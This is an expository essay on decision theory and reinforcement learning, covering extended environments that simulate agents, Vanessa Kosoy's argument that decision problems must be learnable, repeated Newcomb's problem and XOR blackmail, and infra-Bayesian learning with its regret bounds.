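*Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning*, by Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, tests agents in environments that run copies of them without giving them any information about the copies. These extended environments can compute what an agent would do after any history, including one that its own policy could never produce. Two agents that behave identically in every situation they can reach may therefore earn different rewards.

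In one of these environments, Tempting Button, the agent finds a button in a quarter of the rooms it enters. Its reward there is 1 if it pushes the button and −1 if it doesn't. In the other rooms, the agent's action doesn't affect its reward. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent as though there were a button, and the agent gets 1 if the copy would leave it alone and −1 if the copy would push it. If the agent pushes buttons with probability x, its average reward per turn is 0.25(2x − 1) + 0.75(1 − 2x) = 0.5 − x, so the best policy is never to push.

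Alexander and colleagues ran four standard agents for 100,000 steps each, with five random seeds. DQN is Q-learning with a neural network, while A2C and PPO are policy-gradient methods. The average reward is 0.5 − x, so each score also roughly shows how often the agent pushed the button during training.

| Agent | Average reward per turn | Implied probability of pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | −0.449 | 95% |
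| DQN | −0.467 | 97% |
| A2C | −0.498 | Over 99% |
| PPO | −0.242 | 74% |

All four did worse than an agent that ignored its rewards and pushed half the time, which would average 0. This is because the slope of reward with respect to x gets +0.5 from the rooms with a button, where the agent records its choices, and −1.5 from the simulated choices, which it doesn't record. PPO's better score doesn't mean that it had begun to learn this, since the average includes the early part of training and doesn't show which policy the agent was approaching.

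Alexander and colleagues also propose a modification called Reality Check. Before each action, the agent checks whether it would have taken every action in its history. If it would not have taken one of them, it repeats its first action from then on. This never affects the agent's behaviour in a real history. In a history that could not have happened, the agent's simulated copy keeps repeating the same action, so its behaviour is easy to predict.

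Treating the simulation as part of the episode clearly improved both DQN and PPO on two tasks, over 10,000 episodes and ten seeds. In the first task, the agent balances a pole and incurs a penalty unless it acts as it would have if all its past rewards had been zero. In the second, the agent has to act like a copy with half its learning rate. The modification works by making the simulation trivial, so that the environment rewards one fixed action, which any RL agent can learn. It would have no effect in Tempting Button, because the simulated history there changes only the latest observation and contains no action that the agent didn't take.

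## The view that a decision problem counts only if it can be learned

A learner that records the predictor's simulation as part of the episode has to know that there is a simulation. An agent using UDT 1.1 has to know even more about the predictor. The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects to taking such knowledge for granted. In her view, realistic agents have to learn everything they know, so anyone who poses a decision problem should also explain how an agent could learn that it faces that problem.

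Kosoy made this case in an online reply to Finnveden (2019), who had pointed out in *Formalising decision theory is hard* that decision theorists can agree on the answers to a few toy problems and still lack a formal theory that produces those answers. Kosoy replied that the usual approach is confused because it separates learning a model of the world from choosing an action given that model. Decision theorists tend to skip the learning and assume that the model has a particular form, such as a network of causes and effects. Kosoy argues that a type of model means nothing without an algorithm for learning models of that type.

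### Newcomb's problem over many rounds

Kosoy's first example is Newcomb's problem repeated over many rounds. She claims that any RL algorithm will converge to one-boxing there because one-boxing earns more money. Suppose an agent has played 100 rounds against a predictor that is always right, and has one-boxed in half of them. It received a reward of 10 every time it one-boxed and 5 every time it two-boxed. It therefore learns a model in which taking only the opaque box makes the money appear.

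Kosoy says RL naively looks like CDT. An RL agent's model links past actions and observations to new observations, but it includes no causes of the actions, which the agent chooses freely. The agent still one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, because the links it has learned are not physical causes. Finnveden thinks RL without a model of the environment learns the policy that EDT recommends in most or all situations. The two descriptions agree on Newcomb's problem, since an agent that mistakes a correlation for a cause will rank its actions as EDT does.

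Kosoy's claim does not contradict the theorem of Bell and colleagues, under which a value-based learner can settle only on two-boxing, because the claim and the theorem are about different predictors.

### Four predictors

The table compares four predictors, using the payoffs of 10 and 5. The agent one-boxes with probability p, and γ is the discount factor.

| What the predictor does | One-boxing earns | Two-boxing earns | What a value-based learner does |
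|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the action the agent takes | 10 | 5 | One-boxes |
| Reads the agent's action probabilities | 10p | 5 + 10p | Two-boxes, if it settles |
| Copies the agent's previous choice | 10 or 0, then a full box next round | 15 or 5, then an empty box next round | One-boxes if γ is above ½ |
| Inspects the code and ignores the choices | 10 or 0 | 15 or 5 | Two-boxes |

Kosoy notes that a predictor can always match the agent's action only if the agent is deterministic or the predictor has access to the agent's random bits. In both cases the problem is an ordinary MDP, so Kosoy's claim is correct, and Bell and colleagues agree.

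If the predictor reads the agent's probabilities, the theorem of Bell and colleagues applies, so the learner cannot settle on one-boxing. Kosoy calls this variant more difficult, because the agent would struggle to discover the predictor's behaviour empirically. If the agent keeps its probability of one-boxing at ½, for example, it finds a full box half the time whichever action it takes. It can only discover the connection by changing that probability and noticing that full boxes become more or less common.

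Aryal and colleagues tested their planning agent against a predictor of this kind, with 1 in the transparent box instead of 5. A predictor with accuracy α predicted one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α), which equals p when α is 1 and ½ when α is ½. The agent correctly one-boxed whenever α was above 0.55, but it was given α in advance. Kosoy would ask how the agent could have learned α.

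A predictor that copies the agent's previous choice fills the box if the agent one-boxed in the last round. One-boxing reduces the agent's reward by 5 now and raises it by 10 in the next round, which is worth 10γ today, so it is the better choice if 10γ > 5, or γ > ½.

Starting with a full box, an agent that always one-boxes earns a total of 10/(1 − γ), while one that always two-boxes earns 15 + 5γ/(1 − γ). These totals are 100 and 60 at γ = 0.9, but about 16.7 and 18.3 at γ = 0.4, where two-boxing earns more.

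The learner must also keep track of its previous choice. If it includes that choice in the state, the problem is an ordinary MDP and Q-learning finds the right answer. If it treats every round as the same state, it assigns both actions the same future value, so it two-boxes for the extra 5 now, however patient it is. "Any RL algorithm" is therefore too broad in this case, since the claim holds only for patient learners that keep track of what they did.

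Kosoy accepts that a learner will converge to two-boxing against a predictor that inspects its code and ignores its choices. If the code stays the same, the box is full in every round or empty in every round, and two-boxing earns 5 more either way. A predictor that analyses the code well enough will foresee the two-boxing and leave the box empty, so the learner earns 5 per round. If the predictor also has the learner's random seed, it can instead match the box's contents to the learner's action in each round, and the learner one-boxes.

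Kosoy therefore disagrees with Bell and colleagues about which of these predictors matters, not about what RL would do against any one of them. Bell and colleagues think an AI is likely to face a predictor that knows the AI's probabilities but not its random draws. Kosoy is mainly interested in predictors whose behaviour an agent could discover by interacting with them.

### An experiment with repair robots

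Meyer and colleagues' experiment used a predictor that matches the action with a fixed accuracy. They imagined an underwater robot that cannot communicate with its partner and has to decide whether to repair an oil leak. Repairing corresponds to one-boxing. It leaves the robot 1,000 worse off than not repairing, whatever the prediction, but the robot is 2,000 better off if the prediction is that its partner will repair too.

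| | Prediction: partner repairs | Prediction: partner does not repair |
|---|---|---|
| Robot repairs | −2,000 | −4,000 |
| Robot does not repair | −1,000 | −3,000 |

If the prediction matches the robot's action with probability r, repairing is worth 2,000r − 4,000 on average and not repairing is worth −1,000 − 2,000r. These are equal at r = 0.75. Newcomb's problem with payoffs of 10 and 5 has the same threshold, since one-boxing is worth 10r on average and two-boxing is worth 15 − 10r.

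Meyer and colleagues used SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, and had it take a random action with 10% probability. They ran it for 10,000 steps at each accuracy and averaged the results over 50 runs. The learner chose not to repair when the accuracy was close to zero and repaired when it was very high. At around 0.75 it chose at random, as expected when both actions earn the same. A second learner, which averaged its past payoffs, came even closer to the choices that maximise expected utility.

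Another experiment used a prisoner's dilemma in which the partner cooperated with a fixed probability, whatever the robot did. The learners stopped repairing, the cooperative action, when each robot received only its own payoff, but they repaired when each received the sum of both payoffs.

These results support Kosoy's claim for predictors that match the action, but they don't test the theorem of Bell and colleagues. If the predictor had instead read the robot's probability of repairing, with the same error rate, every policy would have had the same ex ante value, but not repairing would have looked better by 1,000 at every accuracy. A learner covered by the theorem could not have settled on repairing, even if the predictor never made a mistake.

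### How much the future has to matter

The agent has to be more patient to one-box when the predictor learns slowly than when it copies the last choice. Suppose the predictor fills the box with a probability equal to the share of the last ten rounds in which the agent one-boxed. One-boxing today then adds an average of 1 to the agent's payoff in each of the next ten rounds, which outweighs the 5 it gives up today only if γ is above about 0.87. If the predictor uses the last 100 rounds instead, γ has to be above about 0.984.

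The AI researcher Abram Demski raised a related case in his exchange with Kosoy, in which the agent meets the predictor only rarely. Discounting can then make two-boxing better each time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 per step and a predictor whose prediction copies the agent's last choice, the agent will two-box if the meetings are 69 or more steps apart. Demski pointed out that such an agent might still prefer to be one that predictably one-boxes, and would commit to one-boxing at the next meeting if it could.

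Kosoy replied that two-boxing is then correct, because the agent prefers a gain now to a larger one later. If the agent could make a commitment visible to the predictor, it would take both boxes now and commit to one-boxing next time. Her reply works if the predictor can learn only from past choices. The policy then affects the reward only through the agent's actions, so RL finds the updateless policy.

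Demski was also thinking of a predictor that is likely to be right in the first round, for example because it has studied the agent's code beforehand. An agent that was going to one-box would then find a full box immediately, so impatience would not justify two-boxing. Kosoy asked how the agent could know that the predictor gets the first round right. The agent might have met many such predictors one after another, but then it would have learned that one-boxing leads to a full box.

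The last round is a harder case for the learning view, because no future reward makes one-boxing worthwhile. Demski argued that a predictor could foresee this, and that the problem would then spread back to earlier rounds. That depends on the predictor. Against one that copies the agent's last choice, an agent with ten rounds and no discounting should one-box nine times and two-box at the end. If the box is full in the first round, the agent earns 105, compared with 100 for always one-boxing. But if the predictor foresees that the agent will two-box in round ten, the box in that round will be empty whatever the agent does in round nine. One-boxing in round nine then gains nothing, and the same reasoning applies to round eight and every round before it.

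Kosoy mostly avoids this difficulty by studying the limit as γ approaches 1. Her agents start from ignorance, and she argues that an agent that discounts steeply has no time to learn. Taking this limit is reasonable for a theory of learning, but it leaves out an agent that learned about predictors long ago and is now meeting one for the last time.

### XOR blackmail

Learning from correlations leads to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but the same habit can cost an agent money. Kosoy's second example, XOR blackmail, shows how. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a version with specific numbers. A house has a 1% chance of a termite infestation that would cause $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict what the owner will do. He sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of these statements is true:

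- There are no termites, and the owner will pay.
- There are termites, and the owner will not pay.

EDT recommends paying, because an owner who has received the letter and pays can conclude that there are no termites. CDT recommends refusing, because paying does not remove termites. *Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* calculates the expected loss of each policy before the letter could arrive and shows that refusing is also the updateless policy.

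| Policy | With termites (1%) | Without termites (99%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | No letter, lose $1,000,000 | Letter, lose $1,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | Letter, lose $1,000,000 | No letter, lose nothing | $10,000 |

An owner who pays has termites just as often as one who refuses. The only differences are that the owner who pays gets the letter in 99% of cases instead of 1%, and pays $1,000 each time.

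An ordinary value-based learner would get this wrong if it met the problem repeatedly. After receiving a letter, it loses $1,000 whenever it pays and $1,000,000 whenever it refuses. Its estimates are accurate averages of what followed each action, so they strongly favour paying. But they don't reflect that the learner receives so many letters because it is willing to pay.

A search that scores whole policies would find that refusing is cheaper, but slowly. The two policies differ by $990 per round on average, while a rare loss of $1,000,000 makes individual rounds vary widely. The learner would need about 80,000 rounds under each policy before the difference was twice its standard error.

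### Learning part of the environment

Kosoy's solution lets the agent learn incomplete models. A complete model gives the probability of every observation after every possible history. An agent is unlikely to have one for an environment that contains a predictor, because such an environment is more complex than the agent. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy connected this difficulty with embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the physical world. Classical RL instead treats an agent as only an input channel and an output channel.

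An incomplete model specifies some features of the environment and leaves the rest open, so a policy has no single expected reward under it. The policy does have a guarantee, which is the lowest expected reward it could earn in any environment that fits the model. Kosoy wants a learner that, for each true model in its prior (the set of hypotheses it starts with), eventually earns at least the best guarantee any policy has under that model.

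Suppose that in each round of XOR blackmail, a letter first arrives or doesn't, then the agent pays or doesn't, and then termites appear or don't. Let p now be the probability of an infestation and c its cost. Kosoy compares two incomplete models.

- Φ1: termites appear with probability p, whatever happens with the letter and the payment. This leaves open how often letters arrive.
- Φ2: if the agent pays the blackmail, there will be no termites. This leaves open how often letters arrive and what happens in rounds without one.

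Under Φ1, refusing gives the best guarantee. An agent that refuses is guaranteed an average of −pc, or −$10,000 per round. For an agent that pays whenever asked, the worst case is a letter in every round, which lowers the guarantee to −$11,000.

Φ2 fits everything the agent has seen, since no round in which it paid ever had termites. But the agent can pay only when a letter arrives, and Φ2 allows for termites in every round with no letter ever arriving. Under Φ2, the agent therefore can't guarantee itself more than −c, or −$1,000,000. It already does better by refusing, so Φ2 has no effect on what the agent ends up doing.

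If the agent's prior includes Φ1 and is learnable, its average reward must converge to at least −$10,000. Termites cost it $10,000 per round on average whatever it does, so it can reach that average only if it almost always refuses to pay. Kosoy concludes that RL with incomplete models solves both XOR blackmail and the repeated Newcomb's problem.

The probability of termites in Φ1 is p only over all rounds, including those without a letter. Kosoy words Φ1 as though the probability were p whether or not a letter had arrived, but an agent that refuses to pay finds termites after every letter, and one that pays never does. The overall probability is enough for the argument, because the average cost depends on the total number of infestations.

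Φ2 is also a weak rival because it is so vague. An agent that has always refused could form a more tempting hypothesis, that paying prevents termites. In its experience, letters arrive in 1% of rounds and termites appear only in those rounds. If the hypothesis were true, paying would reduce the agent's average loss from $10,000 to $10. Nothing it has seen while refusing contradicts this hypothesis.

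The agent would have to try paying to find out. Once it did, letters would start arriving in 99% of rounds. Under the tempting hypothesis, the chance of three letters in a row is one in a million, so the agent would soon have good reason to reject that hypothesis. More modest hypotheses are harder to reject. Paying would be worthwhile even if it reduced the infestation rate by just a tenth of a percentage point, and the agent would probably need tens of thousands of rounds to rule out an effect that small, unless its prior already made it unlikely.

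Demski had a similar worry about Newcomb's problem. An agent that has settled on two-boxing may come to favor a model in which it controls the predictor, while one that has settled on one-boxing may come to favor a model in which it does not, so the agent might never settle permanently. Kosoy answered that if the predictor is simple and learns from past choices, the agent's prior can contain a complete description of it. The agent will then know that one-boxing for long enough makes the box full. This answer does not cover a predictor that reads the agent's probabilities. Kosoy thinks an incomplete model can describe that predictor too, but would be relatively complex and difficult to learn.

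### Which problems are fair

The main objection to Kosoy's position is that it may exclude the hard cases by definition. If a predictor responds to the agent's code and ignores its choices, a program that one-boxes may earn 10 per round while Kosoy's learner earns 5. Someone who judges policies by their ex ante value would count that as a loss of 5 per round, even if the learner could not have discovered it.

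Kosoy replies that some of these problems are not fair tests of an agent. She once joked about a "predictor" whose only code is an instruction to defect, with a comment claiming that it defects only because it knows the agent will. In Newcomb's problem, the equivalent is a program that always leaves the box empty and claims to have predicted two-boxing. It would be absurd to criticise an agent for failing to get this program to fill the box. Kosoy was half serious, since she thinks that a predictor made weaker and weaker eventually becomes something like this. Demski agreed that at some point a predictor must be too weak for the agent to care about.

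But UDT has no difficulty with Kosoy's joke. The box is empty whatever the policy is, so the ex ante value is 5(1 − p) and the updateless policy is to two-box. One-boxing could have the higher ex ante value if the predictor's analysis, however crude, would have given a different answer for a different program. Kosoy's example is a good reason to ask for evidence that a program presented as a predictor is one, but it doesn't show that every predictor of this kind is unfair.

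Chris Leong, another participant in the discussion, questioned the first step of Kosoy's argument, pointing out that people can use a model that separates learning from deciding without believing that the two are separate. Someone can use a formula from calculus to find the volume of a sphere without believing that space is infinitely divisible, because the formula only has to work as an approximation. Similarly, a decision theorist can ask what an agent should do given certain knowledge and leave it to others to explain how the agent might get that knowledge. This is a fair defence of thought experiments, but a designer of RL agents still needs to explain how the agent would get the knowledge.

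Demski accepted that decision theory and learning belong together, but he had a broader idea of what an agent can learn from. An agent that faces a problem only once could first practise on smaller problems of the same kind. He imagined a system that receives the source code of the whole situation, including the predictor and itself, and has some time to think before it acts. It spends part of that time on randomly chosen smaller problems, trying to maximise its score in each one separately. It could learn this way that deciding early is sometimes better, because a slower predictor can then work out what it will do. But it might learn this too late, in which case two-boxing is probably the best it can do.

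Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and described how an agent with incomplete models might learn the same lesson. In her version, the predictor sees the agent's internal state and random bits at the start of each round and tries to simulate the agent. It succeeds unless the agent runs a program that takes too much computation to simulate, in which case the predictor might, for example, assume that the agent will two-box. The agent can learn the incomplete model that the box will be full if it runs no such program and one-boxes. With the payoffs used here, doing so guarantees 10 per round, the best the agent can do if it cannot exploit the predictor. The agent would therefore learn to keep its thinking simple enough for the predictor to simulate.

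This narrows the disagreement considerably, because it means an agent can learn to handle some predictors that examine its program, provided it has repeated experience with them or with similar enough problems. Kosoy accepts that her learners fail at counterfactual mugging unless they can commit in advance, but she is not convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve it. She suggests that an agent that suspected it might face such a situation could build a successor that can make commitments.

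## Infra-Bayesian learners

Kosoy's work on incomplete models grew into a broader theory, infra-Bayesianism, which is the most developed proposal for an agent that learns from experience and still keeps to the plan it would have chosen in advance. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), by Diffractor (a pseudonym) and Vanessa Kosoy, sets out the basic ideas. It starts from a weakness of Bayesian learning that becomes hard to avoid once the world contains predictors.

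### When no hypothesis is true

A Bayesian learner gives each of its hypotheses a probability and raises the probability of those that predict its observations well. The standard guarantee is that it eventually does about as well as an agent that knew the true hypothesis from the start. This assumes that the learner's hypotheses include the true one.

Diffractor and Kosoy argue that an agent in the real world cannot meet this condition, because the world contains the agent and is too complex for the agent to describe exactly.

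Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, describe the same difficulty in a game. Alice and Bob each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H, and each wants a strategy that does well against every member of H. Such a strategy may not belong to H. If Alice and Bob both use strategies outside H, each player's assumption about the other is false.

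A Bayesian learner can fail on Newcomb's problem. Suppose it plays many rounds against a predictor that reads its action probabilities, and each of its hypotheses gives the opaque box a fixed probability m of being full, whatever the agent's policy. Two-boxing earns 5 more under every hypothesis, so the agent two-boxes. The predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent grows increasingly confident that m is close to zero. Its beliefs fit everything it sees, but it earns only 5 per round and never considers that one-boxing would fill the box.

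### Choosing by the worst case

Like an incomplete model, an infra-Bayesian hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, such as all those in which every other bit is 0. The agent has Knightian uncertainty within the set, meaning it does not assign probabilities to the members. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected utility. Diffractor and Kosoy imagine an adversary, Murphy, who sees the agent's policy and picks the distribution in the set that gives the policy the lowest expected utility.

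This maximin rule is older than infra-Bayesianism. Kosoy and Pathak point out that Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived it in 1989 from axioms about preferences.

An agent with several hypotheses can also assign each one a prior probability. It then finds a policy's worst-case expected utility under each hypothesis and averages these values, weighted by the prior. When every hypothesis contains a single distribution, this average is the policy's Bayesian expected utility.

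Sets of distributions are enough for choosing a policy at the start, but not for updating it later. Diffractor and Kosoy therefore use sets of affine measures, or a-measures. An a-measure is a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over complete histories, λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount of utility, called the offset. If f gives the utility of each history, the a-measure assigns it the value

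λ · E_μ[f] + b.

The lower expectation of f is the lowest value any a-measure in the set assigns to it. Before the agent has observed anything, an ordinary probability distribution has λ = 1 and b = 0. After an observation, λ reflects how likely that observation was, and b is the utility the agent expected from the branches the observation ruled out.

### An update that remembers the other branch

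Diffractor and Kosoy explain the offset with an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in.

- In Copy, it earns 1 for saying what the coin shows and nothing otherwise.
- In Reverse Heads, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and nothing for saying "heads".

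| Says after heads | Says after tails | Value in Copy | Value in Reverse Heads | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Tails" | "Tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| "Heads" | "Tails" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Heads" | "Heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | "Heads" | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The best deterministic plan is always to say "tails". If the coin lands heads and the agent simply conditions both environments on that result, saying "heads" earns 1 in Copy and 0 in Reverse Heads, while saying "tails" earns 0 in Copy and 1 in Reverse Heads. Both options have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

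The infra-Bayesian update avoids this in three steps.

1. It keeps only the part of each distribution in which the coin landed heads. This reduces λ from 1 to 0.5 in both environments.
2. It adds the expected value of the tails branch to b. The agent would have said "tails" there, earning 1 in Copy and 0.5 in Reverse Heads. That branch had probability 0.5, so b becomes 0.5 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads.
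3. It rescales all the values so that earning nothing from now on has a lower expectation of 0 and earning 1 for certain has a lower expectation of 1. Here those two lower expectations start at 0.25 and 0.75, so the agent subtracts 0.25 from every value and divides by 0.5.

Before the rescaling, saying "tails" is worth 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in Copy and 0.5 · 1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in Reverse Heads. Saying "heads" is worth 1 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. The worst case is therefore 0.5 for "tails" and 0.25 for "heads", the same as before the toss. Rescaling doesn't change their order, so the agent says "tails", as it planned.

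The offset affects the choice only because it differs between the environments. In Copy, the agent has already secured 0.5 from the tails branch, so it would keep that amount even if it earned nothing after heads. With only one a-measure, b would add the same amount to both options, and the update would reduce to Bayes' rule.

The offset also depends on what the agent would have done after tails. If it would have said "heads", b is 0 in Copy and 0.25 in Reverse Heads. After seeing heads, the agent then prefers to say "heads", because its worst case is 0.25 instead of 0. To update correctly, an agent therefore has to know its own policy in situations that did not arise. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, a later post in the same series, treats this as a theoretical ideal that real agents do not meet.

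The post also proves that the update is dynamically consistent. If the agent prefers one way of continuing to another after an observation, it would have ranked them the same way beforehand, given what it does in the other branches. The last condition matters because an agent that plans to say "heads" in both cases has a worst case of 0.25 and can't improve on this by changing its answer in only one branch. Like UDT 1.1, the agent has to choose the whole policy at the start to be sure of finding the best one.

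### How a hypothesis can include a predictor

The environments in the coin example respond only to what the agent says. To represent a predictor, Diffractor and Kosoy replace the one environment that depends on the policy with a set of ordinary environments, one for each policy the predictor might expect. If the agent ever departs from the policy expected in its environment, it reaches an imaginary state called Nirvana, where its reward is infinite.

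With the usual payoffs of 10 and 5, a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem gives this table.

| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | 10 | Nirvana | 10 |
| Agent two-boxes | Nirvana | 5 | 5 |

Murphy chooses the worst environment for the agent, so he avoids any in which it could reach Nirvana. This leaves only the environment whose prediction matches what the agent actually does. The agent can therefore guarantee 10 by one-boxing but only 5 by two-boxing. Its policy affects the contents of the box through Murphy's choice of environment, even though each environment responds only to actions.

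Infinite reward works only if the agent's policy is deterministic. An agent that randomises has some chance of departing from whatever deterministic policy is built into an environment, so it could reach Nirvana in every environment. Diffractor and Kosoy instead treat randomising as an action, in which the agent sends a request to a random number generator and the environment returns the result. This can represent the kind of predictor that Bell and colleagues had in mind, which foresees the agent's request to one-box with probability p but not the result.

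Nirvana could instead give a reward of 1 at every later step, which makes the mathematics cleaner and fits better with learning theory. But the reward may then be too small to rule out a false prediction about a situation that is very unlikely or far in the future.

### False predictions that the agent cannot expose

The Nirvana trick works only if an agent that the predictor has misjudged has some chance of acting against the prediction. Diffractor and Kosoy call hypotheses with this property pseudocausal. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem is pseudocausal if the predictor sometimes errs, but not if it is perfect.

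Suppose the agent would take one box on seeing a full box and both on seeing an empty one. In one environment, the prediction is that the agent will take both boxes whatever it sees. If the predictor is perfect, it then always leaves the box empty, so the agent takes both boxes, as predicted, and earns 5. The agent would contradict the prediction only on seeing a full box, which never happens. Murphy can therefore choose this environment, and the agent's policy guarantees no more than always taking both boxes does.

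Now suppose the predictor gets the box's contents wrong with probability ε. In the same environment, the agent sees a full box with probability ε, takes only that box and reaches Nirvana. Its expected reward is therefore infinite for any ε above zero, so Murphy has to avoid this environment. The updateless policy then guarantees an expected reward of 10 − 5ε, while always taking both boxes guarantees 5 + 10ε, so the updateless policy is better if ε is below ⅓.

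Perfect predictors cause no trouble when the agent makes a bad situation worse to prevent it from arising. An owner who refuses to pay in XOR blackmail does this, and counterfactual mugging is pseudocausal too. The problem arises when the agent has to make a good situation worse to bring it about, because a false prediction can then keep the agent out of it. Perkins's learner has a similar weakness in the transparent version.

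*Belief Functions and Decision Theory* offers several ways around this limit. One is to make the agent explore occasionally, with a predictor that takes the exploration into account. Another is to give the observations that would expose a false prediction an infinitesimal probability instead of zero. A third is to replace the set of environments with a belief function, which lists the a-measures possible under each policy. For the perfect transparent predictor, the list for the updateless policy contains only a full box and a reward of 10.

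The post uses belief functions to prove that maximin choice agrees with UDT whenever the agent knows how a single environment responds to its policy. If the agent has Knightian uncertainty over a set of such environments, it chooses the policy with the highest worst-case ex ante value. The proof requires that changes to the policy in the distant future have little effect now. For example, it covers a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the box only if the agent will one-box for the next 100 rounds, but not one in which the agent must one-box forever. The theory also assumed that agents remember their past, so at this stage it did not cover the absent-minded driver problem.

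### What it means to learn a hypothesis

The theorem is about choosing well and doesn't cover learning. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* calls its treatment of the standard problems "cheating, in a sense", because the agent starts with the right hypothesis. It says the more interesting question is whether an agent with a broad prior could learn a decision problem by meeting it repeatedly.

It does define success, in terms of regret. A policy's regret under a hypothesis is the best guarantee that any policy has under that hypothesis, minus this policy's guarantee. A collection of hypotheses is learnable if an agent that doesn't know which hypothesis holds can bring its regret to zero under each of them as the discount factor approaches 1. Some collections are not learnable because they contain traps. For example, if pressing a button ruins the agent permanently under one hypothesis but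 is the only way to get any reward under another, no agent can do well under both.

If a collection of hypotheses is learnable, an agent will learn it by maximising its lower expectation under any prior over the collection that gives every hypothesis some weight. This result doesn't establish which collections are learnable, how long learning takes or how much computation it needs. Later work on regret bounds addresses these questions in simpler settings.

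### Regret bounds since 2024

The simplest setting is a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and observes an outcome. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives each arm a fixed but unknown set of distributions over outcomes. In each round, after the learner chooses an arm, an adversary picks any distribution from that arm's set. If V is the best guarantee that any arm offers under the true hypothesis, the learner's regret over T rounds is

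T · V − (its expected total reward).

For hypotheses with a certain linear structure, Kosoy gave an algorithm whose regret over T rounds grows roughly as √T. The average regret per round therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so 100 times as many rounds make it about ten times smaller.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends this approach to a much larger class of problems. Its algorithm combines a method for making predictions with one for choosing actions.

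- The predictions come from an imaginary betting market in which every hypothesis has a bettor. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. If the odds kept contradicting a true hypothesis, its bettor would profit steadily, which is impossible when total wealth is fixed. The odds therefore have to become consistent with the hypothesis. One additional bettor profits when the odds overestimate the reward.
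- To choose its actions, the algorithm looks for probabilities that keep regret low under every hypothesis that the resulting observations would not help to rule out.

The environment may change over time and react to everything the learner has done. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the learner's average reward has to approach the best guarantee that any true one offers. For example, suppose the learner has two true hypotheses, one that arm 2's expected reward is always at least 0.4 and another that arm 1's is always at least 0.6. A learner with low regret must eventually average about 0.6 or more. If it has only the hypothesis about arm 2, it can average 0.4 without any regret, even if arm 1 would have given a reward of 0.7 in every round.

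Appel and Kosoy choose this modest standard because, in some multi-step problems, regret measured against the best fixed choice in hindsight grows exponentially with the number of steps per episode. Measured against the best guarantee, their algorithm's regret is at most about H√(S³AT) over T episodes in problems with H steps, S states and A actions. The earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve a similar bound.

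Kosoy and Pathak found a special case with an efficient algorithm. The arms and the outcomes each fill a ball, and every hypothesis is a set of linear equations that relate the chosen arm to the average outcome. The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball that represents the combinations of arm and outcome there is reason to believe are possible. It picks the arm that looks best after a penalty for outcomes far outside the ellipsoid, and plays that arm until the average outcome is too far outside the ellipsoid, given the number of rounds played. It then enlarges the ellipsoid to account for that average. The number of enlargements grows only as log T, and the total regret roughly as √T.

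The problem becomes NP-hard after either of two small changes: letting the outcomes fill a simplex (the set of all probability distributions over a finite list) or letting the arms fill a general polytope. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy when the hypothesis is known, but learning is still hard. An efficient infra-Bayesian learner for realistic environments would therefore need hypotheses with a lot of special structure.

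### Whether the bounds cover Newcomb's problem

The efficient algorithm can learn to one-box if its arms are whole policies. Suppose the learner picks a value of p in each round, and the predictor reads that value and fills the box with probability p. The average reward is 5 + 5p. This is linear in the arm, so Kosoy and Pathak cover the problem, and the learner's average reward approaches 10. This works for the same reason that whole-policy search does. An ordinary algorithm for linear bandits would also find p = 1, without having to consider worst cases.

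The bounds guarantee much less reward if the arms are the two actions and the predictor reads the learner's probability of choosing each one. They still apply, because that probability depends only on the learner's program and its history, and Appel and Kosoy allow the environment to respond to history in any way. But if the learner tries a range of probabilities, it can conclude only that the box may be full or empty. Two-boxing then guarantees 5 and one-boxing guarantees nothing, so the bounds ensure only 5 per round.

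The bound can even rule out steady one-boxing. Suppose one of the learner's hypotheses is that the box is always full. A learner that one-boxed in every round would see exactly what this hypothesis predicts. If the hypothesis were true, low regret would require the learner to two-box and earn 15. The learner can't distinguish this case from facing the predictor, so a low-regret learner can't one-box forever against the predictor either. Bell and colleagues found the same obstacle for value-based learners, and it arises here because the learner is again comparing actions.

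In Appel and Kosoy's episodic problems, the learner each round chooses a policy for a whole episode. A designer could use this to get updateless behaviour, as long as the predictor responds to the policy for that episode and the learner has a hypothesis about the response.

### The first implementation

The planning agent tested earlier on Newcomb's problem is Aryal and colleagues' proof of concept for infra-Bayesian RL. It handles problems with one state and a finite number of outcomes. It represents its beliefs as a finite list of a-measures, which are the corners of a larger set. The corners are enough because the lowest value in the set always occurs at a corner and the update creates no new corners. At each step, the agent calculates the lower expectation of every policy on a grid, picks the best policy, draws an action from it and updates its beliefs.

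To check the program, Aryal and colleagues ran it with a single a-measure on four ordinary two-armed bandits. As the theory predicts, the agent learned and chose exactly as a Bayesian agent did.

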